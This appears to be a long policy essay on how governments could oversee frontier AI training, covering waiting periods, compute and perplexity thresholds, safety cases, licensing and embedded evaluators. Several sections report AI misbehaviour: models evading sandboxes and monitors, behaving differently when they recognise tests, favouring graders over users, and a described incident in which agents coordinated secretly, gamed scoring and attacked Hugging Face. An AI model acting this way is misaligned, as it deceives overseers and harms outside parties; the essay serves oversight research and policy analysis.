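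Research would continue during the waiting period, with staff using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research three times as fast as unaided work and the new one makes it 3.6 times as fast. Sixty days with the old model produce as much as 50 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait delays the developer by ten days. If the new model made research twice as fast as the old one did, the delay would be 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows a developer most when each model is a big advance on the last, which is also when slowing development is most useful.

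Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the policy in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. These figures depend on a forecast of things nobody has observed, but, as in the example above, the delays are short because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* had argued in September for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. He hoped that pacing might add "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not add that much.

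The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers a much stricter option, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. One reader objected that capabilities would build up for months without real-world feedback on alignment, and that it would be hard to say when a model's training had ended.

A longer wait gives researchers more time to find dangers, but it also delays the use of a useful model. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay very substantial, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A 90-day wait could therefore use up most of a developer's lead. If every American developer had to wait, each would lose less of its lead, but the requirement wouldn't slow rivals abroad.

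According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could also extend the wait. This would change the scheme considerably, because officials deciding whether a particular model needs another 60 days would have to understand it about as well as they would to license it.

### Compute thresholds

Officials can estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each token the model reads. A model that uses 500 billion parameters on each of 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer reports using 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40% of that, the total is again about 6 × 10²⁵. To hide a run, a developer would have to falsify both sets of records, and probably its electricity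 bills.

That run would count as large under the EU's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, but not under the Californian and New York laws, which set the threshold at 10²⁶. Anthropic's legislative framework of June 2026 combines a 10²⁵ threshold with a company-size test, which a developer would meet with more than $500 million in AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

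Regulators need little knowledge to apply these thresholds because they measure what goes into a model, but the thresholds work only as long as inputs predict danger. Reinforcement learning weakens that link because it can add a great deal of ability with much less computation than pretraining took, and a developer can repeat it on the same base model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken less training computation than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. A law also has to specify whether the computation used for the model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning counts towards the total.

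Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an employee of the evaluator METR who considers this a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 10²⁴ in two years, so it would fall below the threshold and go unnoticed.

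Computation used to run a model causes a different problem, because it can make a system much more dangerous without adding to the training total. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of server in 2% of attempts and can detect when it has succeeded. If a customer pays for 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold every year, or attach duties to companies instead of models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. The threshold is still an easy way to decide which developers deserve attention, but it is a poor basis for forbidding a particular training run.

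### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is based on a measurement of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific proposal of this kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. He wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Its logarithm, the log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower score.

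The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* collects OpenAI's figures. The middle column below shows the probability that the model typically gave to the right token, calculated from those figures on the assumption that they use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
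| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (an unnamed model) | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. No public authority would back the pact. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed. Amodei's fifth principle would put something similar into law. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, his September essay suggested checkpoints at which a model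 that reaches a certain capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance or go into use.

A major advantage of perplexity for a regulator is that developers can forecast it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described how the company predicted the finished model's score on its internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. An official could therefore apply a limit before a run began, as well as during it. But officials can't tell from the score which abilities the model will have. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted the earlier abilities from the numbers, and he admits that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. So a regulator could easily check whether a model had crossed a limit, but would find it hard to decide where to set it.

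Scores per token are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose one developer splits 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, while another splits them into 400 tokens and scores 0.5. Both predicted the passage equally well, since 250 × 0.8 and 400 × 0.5 both equal 200, but the second appears to be far past a limit of 0.68. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes this difference, but the score still depends on which text is used, and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code.

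Like compute thresholds, the measure can miss gains in ability. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and Mowshowitz describes the score as essentially a measure of pretraining. A developer could stay at 0.76 and keep adding ability through reinforcement learning.

Developers normally want good scores, but a developer close to the limit would want a worse one and could easily get it, for instance by choosing unfamiliar text. Inspectors would therefore have to choose the text and run the test themselves.

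### Safety cases

To review a safety case, an official has to follow an argument about one particular run. For the run in which a model can use the live internet, again, the developer might argue that the model gets past the sandbox to a forbidden server in at most 1% of such runs, and that the monitors miss 5% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in at most one run in 2,000. But a model clever enough to get past the sandbox may also be clever enough to hide from the monitors. If the monitors miss almost every escape by such a model, the figure could be nearly one in 100. The developer's tests of each safeguard could look the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to judge whether the failures tend to occur together, which takes experience with similar models.

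Other industries have relied on bad safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. He criticised the manufacturer that wrote it, the defence ministry team that managed it and the outside adviser that should have questioned it. He also concluded that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Frontier models have not been in use long enough to have even that kind of record.

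Developers currently review their own safety arguments. OpenAI's September guidelines assign this review to its senior staff. Anthropic says that it assesses the risks before each more powerful training run and that its Responsible Scaling Officer signs the assessment. Amodei would require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train any new frontier model or deploy it internally. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the idea but asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone can write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already keeps one framework to comply with Californian law and another that it takes seriously.

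Pachocki wants experts to attack safety cases before developers first use a new model. This makes the reviewer's task easier, because finding one flaw in an argument takes less knowledge than establishing that there are none. An expert who shows that the monitors miss a disguised escape has a good reason to refuse the run. The expert would learn much less from finding nothing in three weeks, but would still have to decide by a deadline.

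If a reviewer wrongly approves a run, the official approval may make the developer's own staff less watchful and help the company in court. A wrong refusal does less harm if the developer can fix its argument and apply again, which for the internet run might mean two more weeks of tests on copies of websites. The harm is greater if the reviewer asks for proof that current science can't supply, because no amount of extra work will then be enough.

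### Licences and the power to stop a run

A licensing authority could refuse a training run, attach conditions to it or stop it midway. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued for modelling AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could run the tests. The government could then block or reverse a release.

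Amodei grants the Hayekian point about regulators. He thinks it counted heavily against binding rules in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that the risks are now clear enough for narrow rules. This is the judgement of an executive whose own company would need the licence. OpenAI had published a different plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's plan would have no power to block deployment. It adds that much of the plan, including its thresholds and the bodies that would assess models, does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build most of it.

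By November, Amodei wanted regulators to be able to block internal training and deployment too. The aviation comparison is weaker for these internal decisions. An aircraft regulator certifies a design, and every aircraft built to that design should fly the same way. A model in training changes every day, so a licence to train has to cover a plan and a range of possible results. To know when the run has left that range, the authority has to either read the developer's monitoring data or have someone on duty inside the company.

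Stopping a training run is expensive but can be worthwhile even on weak evidence. Suppose a run occupies 100,000 chips at $2.50 per chip per hour. A wrongful stop then wastes $6 million a day, or less if the chips can do other work. If the feared accident would cost outsiders $10 billion, a one-day stop pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that accident by 0.06 percentage points. A two-week stop costs $84 million and would need to lower the chance by 0.84 points. An authority can therefore reasonably halt a run on suspicion but needs better evidence to keep it halted. Officials who bear none of the cost may keep a run halted for too long. This estimate also leaves out the developer's lost lead, which could be worth more than the idle chips.

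It is doubtful that the American government already has this power. The AI Futures Project claims that the government could already require companies to pace frontier development, with little time to set up. A reader replied that no statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability, and that the likely candidates are poorly suited to the purpose. These are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Supreme Court has ruled does not authorise peacetime tariffs, and the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to make factories produce more. The reader added that Congress would need to pass a law and an agency would need to write detailed rules, which together would take four to six years. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency bills within days.

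An emergency law could impose a waiting period or a cap on computation within weeks, because neither needs many skilled inspectors, but creating an agency able to judge safety cases would take longer. According to one reader's summary, AI Futures' plan also starts with simple rules on the allocation of computation, builds up auditing capacity, and leaves detailed regulation of risk until competent institutions exist.

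### The comparison with drug approval

Companies that want to sell a new medicine must first prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a long history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked whether the same method would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments the company must run. They think simply copying the FDA's method would work badly for AI, for four reasons.

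First, the product is hard to define. A drug has a fixed chemical composition, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or give it more computation, and it isn't obvious which of these changes makes it a new product. Second, the uncertainty about harms is hard to quantify. Drug trials compare patients who take a medicine with similar patients who don't, and statisticians can calculate how many patients they need to detect a given side effect, but nobody can calculate how many tests it would take to detect a model's ability that nobody has thought of.

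Carpenter and Ezell also note that harm from AI may spread. Unlike a bad drug, which injures the people who take it, a model that escapes or is stolen can injure people who never used it. Finally, several companies may share the work of building and running an AI system, so an agency would have to decide what approval each one needs. This is less of a problem for training than for release, since one developer usually controls the whole training run.

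Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval later. They think regulators could learn enough from lighter rules and better tests to overcome some of these problems.

In drug law, the closest parallel to control of training is the regulation of early experiments. Before a company gives a new drug to people, it must send the FDA its laboratory results and its plan for the trial. It may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, and the agency can also halt a trial that is under way. A training authority could work the same way. The deadline would protect developers from indefinite delay, but it would also let a run go ahead if the authority had too few staff to review it in time.

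The slowness of the full process is a serious difficulty. In his June essay, Amodei lists drugs among the models for regulating AI. He also writes there that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to go from entering the regulatory pipeline to approval, and he wants medical regulators to move much faster. New frontier models replace old ones within months. A process one-twentieth as long would still take more than four months, which is longer than his proposed waiting period.

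Drugs also provide the best evidence on the two kinds of mistake. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide because she found the safety data inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in countries where it was sold. Kelsey did not know that it harmed fetuses, but the law let her withhold approval while the company had not answered her questions.

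Congress then made drug approval stricter in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and left patients worse off overall, although later researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. Critics could estimate the harm from delay partly by looking at Britain, where many drugs reached patients years earlier. A regulator of AI training would have hardly any such comparisons to learn from, because there are so few frontier developers and most of them are in one country.

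### The American orders of June 2026

In June 2026 a US export-control order took Anthropic's models offline, and the government later lifted the order. Export-control law governs who may receive a technology. Officials can require a licence before a company gives foreigners access, and they can treat access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that serves a model over the internet can rarely be sure of every user's nationality, so a rule about foreigners can in practice close the service to everyone.

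How far the episode supports expert control depends on what the officials knew about the models and what conditions had to be met for the models to return. Export-control law doesn't require officials to disclose either. A 2018 statute exempts these decisions from the usual public consultation and from most court review. Officials can therefore act quickly on secret intelligence, but outsiders have little chance of telling a well-founded order from a hasty one. The lifting of an order doesn't show which it was, because officials may lift it after the company has repaired a fault, after learning that the danger was smaller than they feared, or in response to complaints from customers and politicians.

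Executive Order 14409, the Trump administration's order on AI, evidently did not include compulsory tests for judging such cases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the order should go further and require them. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't require private companies to get a licence unless a statute already allows that.

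The government showed that it can withdraw a finished model without waiting for a new law, which is some evidence against the claim that officials are always too slow to control AI. It is much weaker evidence about controlling training. Officials can test a finished model before withdrawing it, but they have no finished model to test when they stop a training run. Customers also notice a withdrawal at once and complain, and the company can switch the same model back on if the order was a mistake.

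After a model is withdrawn from the public, the company can still use it internally to help build its successor. An export-control order could affect work inside the company if it barred foreign employees from working on a model, since many AI researchers are not American citizens. That would slow training, but it would remove people based on their citizenship, regardless of what they were working on or how safely they worked.

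### The objection to state power

Dean Ball, who wrote the paper on entity-based regulation with Ramakrishnan and advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, objects to both licensing and nationalisation. He doubts that officials know enough, and he fears the power these schemes would give the state. An agency that can refuse permission to train can demand other things in return for granting it. It might favour a loyal company, or insist on models whose answers suit the president.

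This worry is more than theoretical. In early 2026, the Department of Defense punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its restrictions on military use. If the same government had held a licence that Anthropic needed for its next training run, it could have used that control to make Anthropic less cautious. Freedom Bunker reports a related complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei's November essay discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

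Amodei's June essay addressed the problem by proposing to confine the blocking power to four named risks and add protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also warns against overly broad regulatory power. Lawmakers could go further and require written reasons, quick appeals to a judge, and approval by default if the agency misses its deadline. These safeguards are worth having, but they would also limit the agency. It would have no power over a fifth danger that appeared during training, and it couldn't easily act on an expert's hunch if it had to prove its case to a judge. The more a legislature fears abuse of the power, the more it should prefer simple rules such as waiting periods, which leave officials few decisions to trade for favours.

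In a publicly run project, the government would know as much as the developer, because officials would employ the people who do the training. Defenders of such a project also stress security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, partly because he thought private companies could not protect their models from foreign spies.

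The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual precedent for direct control. The government ran the project but relied on contractors, such as the chemical company DuPont, for knowledge that officials lacked. A public AI project would probably have to hire or requisition much of the existing developers' staff. They would bring their tacit knowledge, but they would still be as uncertain about what the next model will do.

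Public ownership would not by itself make an AI project careful about harm to outsiders. The Hanford site in Washington State, built for the Manhattan Project, made plutonium for the government for decades. It leaked radioactive waste into the ground, and the government now expects the clean-up to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. For most of the time Hanford was producing plutonium, the agency in charge also judged its own safety, and it could keep outsiders away on grounds of national security. A secret AI project could hide its mistakes in the same way.

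## How much can outsiders learn about what happens inside a developer?

Anyone who approves or halts a training run needs information from inside the company. Outsiders can test a model remotely, read the reports the developer must file by law, or work on site at the company. So far, they have had the deepest access only when a developer invited them.

### Tests of finished models

The best-known government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI, set up in 2023, has more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, has had a much smaller staff. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Both institutes depend on developers to give them access to models voluntarily, usually shortly before release and sometimes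 with certain safeguards switched off. AISI also aims to test a model that overtakes the previous best during training, and to test again after big changes such as connecting the model to web search.

These tests find flaws that developers have missed. In July 2025 CAISI discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with an attack on the model itself, CAISI's testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of learning about them. By late 2025 the British testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had examined, though this took ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Governments can also test for dangers involving information that a developer may not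 be allowed to see, such as classified details of nuclear weapon design.

A test just before release reveals little about how the developer trained the model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that many risks depend as much on the developer's monitors and procedures as on the model. An institute with access only to the model can't examine the monitors or procedures.

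### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises them. Many tests have telltale features, such as an invented company or an improbably convenient chance to cheat. A model may pick up on these because its training data describes such tests, or because training rewarded good behaviour in similar situations, so it can behave differently without a deliberate plan to deceive anyone.

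If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of their tests. Similarly, 300 tests with no failures would normally suggest a true failure rate below 1%, but if the model recognised 240 of them, only 60 were informative and the rate could be as high as 5%. Testers rarely know how many tests the model recognised, so they can't simply correct for this.

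In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests by showing them 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1, while a comparison group of people scored 0.92. The same year, Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from automated audits. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at recognising tests.

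One remedy, proposed by Apollo Research, is to have outsiders assess whole training runs to learn how a model came to behave as it does. The assessment would include intermediate versions of the model, the practice tasks, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in earlier work with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured what the grader preferred over what the user had asked for as reinforcement learning went on. Testing only the final version couldn't have revealed that trend, and the records that do usually stay inside the company.

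### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act is very similar but shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew every two years.

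In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents even if they never release the model involved. The European Commission can also demand documents or evaluate a model itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what these rules don't reveal to outsiders. Both state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". A developer could decide for itself whether 50 researchers using a model for three weeks counts. In Europe, the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the model goes on the market. Until then, the Commission mostly has the developer's high-level description of its safety process.

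Internal models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a developer assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March its abilities may be very different, even though the developer judged each adjustment too small to disclose. The state receives the developer's conclusions in a quarterly summary without the underlying test data, and neither state law gives officials a way to check them.

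Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem. A bill in Congress would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which companies to ask. This seems less serious for frontier models, because the few companies that train them are well known. It is harder to know what to ask for, because officials can't request an internal model's logs without knowing that the model exists, and New York's register lists developers but not the models they use internally.

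None of these laws can make a developer report what it hasn't noticed. If OpenAI had written an honest quarterly summary on 30 June 2026, the summary would probably still have omitted its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal eleven days earlier.

Lawsuits are another source of information. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested that accusation. But litigation lets a state demand internal documents and question employees under oath, though usually long after the training run has ended.

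### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer and have almost the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, points out that inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

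Charnock and colleagues divide the design of such a scheme into seven questions. The table compares their recommendations with some of the terms OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to. The OpenAI terms come from *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator that is due to spend six weeks at the company. The Anthropic terms are for the nonprofit METR and come mainly from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

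| Design question | GovAI's recommendation | Terms agreed so far |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions, and model alignment | METR: Anthropic's models, safety practices and incidents. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests |
| How do they gather information? | Through the same systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work | METR: tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Transluce: selected models, tests and transcripts |
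| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement. Transluce: six weeks |
| When do they look? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Transluce: from early December, by agreement |
| What terms govern the work? | Rules on access, secrecy, independence and legal protection, settled beforehand | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access |
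| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | METR: no prior approval, but Anthropic may redact certain categories. Transluce: nothing about internal-only models |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee, then the board, and a government body if that fails | Transluce can go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Anthropic has come close to keeping its promise, but with only one evaluator. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops and office space, and it encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. If Anthropic redacts something, METR can describe the kind of information involved and say whether it agrees with the redaction. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports these details and adds that evaluators on a lower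 tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. OpenAI acknowledges that this task is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

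In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the four projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This seems a serious omission, because a regulator that relied on a developer's written safety plan would need that check more than any other. METR's project is still valuable evidence for training rules, because it gives outsiders access to intermediate model versions and monitoring records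 from a real frontier training run.

Apollo's published principles for this kind of work centre on testing specific claims and reporting the results publicly. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims about models undermining their developers' control: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evaluators can refute a specific claim, whereas a general review of a huge company might never end. However, they may overlook a danger that none of the claims covers.

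### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in shows how much three people can learn in a few days. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, to its offices, where they worked for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their attempt to establish what the AI agents had done and why.

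The records were far too large to read by hand in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hack, to search and summarise them. Wijk said afterwards that Sol's analysis was very credulous and often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the team noticed no cases of Sol lying but was not confident that it would have detected them.

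The 91-page report found that about 1,200 agents had worked together through a message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. The agents looked for ways to make the automated scoring system accept false answers, and they attacked Hugging Face as part of their research into how that system worked. Some accepted failure on their own tasks to help the group. The agents also tried to keep their plans secret. The report was the fullest public account of the incident and revealed important details for the first time.

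The investigators couldn't run their own queries on the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant infrastructure. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told a panel that these limits left basic questions open, including how far the hack had reached into OpenAI's own systems. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack. Wijk and colleagues give a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Both periods are much shorter than the roughly two months of agent activity that OpenAI covered, in less depth, in its own report.

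The most important missing information for regulating training is what caused the misbehaviour. METR has since called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Without those answers, a regulator would know that something had gone badly wrong at OpenAI but not which training decision it should have refused.

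### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR had more time for its second investigation, into how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and AI use. Anthropic and METR had arranged this investigation before the September promises, and it is separate from the embedded team's work. METR published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

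The main measurement is an index that combines each model's scores on many tests into one number. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change, and it attributes very roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's growing contribution.

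Outsiders could hardly have measured the speedup at Anthropic from public information, because much of the evidence came from models the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that one model had made an unusual jump while the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

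Access to staff opinion was less useful. In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

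The result is very uncertain. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also cautions. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

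Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could say so and list the main items. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason to withhold the details from competitors, but not from a government agency that can keep them secret. A regulator with the power to stop a training run would need a right to see the unredacted version.

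### Which gaps in knowledge access can close

Facts the developer already has are the easiest of the three kinds of missing knowledge to obtain once evaluators get inside. Anthropic could supply the scores of its unreleased models as soon as it chose to, and OpenAI had the message-board records. A law could compel this kind of disclosure if officials knew what to ask for.

Tacit knowledge has been much harder to reach, partly because of the rules on talking to staff. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These rules protect OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but they also keep an engineer's well-founded, undocumented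 concerns out of the public report. Six people who spend a year beside Anthropic's engineers should pick up far more of this knowledge than visitors on a short project, but they have only just started.

Evaluators have also found flaws that nobody at the developer knew about. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. The public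 received only a broad summary of their 61-page report.

This is good evidence against the view that a developer always knows more about its systems than any outsider could. But it concerns monitoring software, which skilled people can attack and repair. Evaluators have no such advantage in predicting how a model will change with further training. Even after seeing the redacted evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very unsure how to interpret it.

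### Money, computing power and independence

Most of this work has been unpaid. METR took no money from Anthropic for the acceleration study, and Transluce will take none from OpenAI. But evaluators need a lot of computing power, and developers often supply it. Frazier said that the Hugging Face investigators used $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports his warning of a "tokenocracy", in which only people who can afford access to models and chips can hold the companies to account. An investigator who relies on the developer's credits can examine only as much as the developer will pay for, even if nobody interferes with the analysis.

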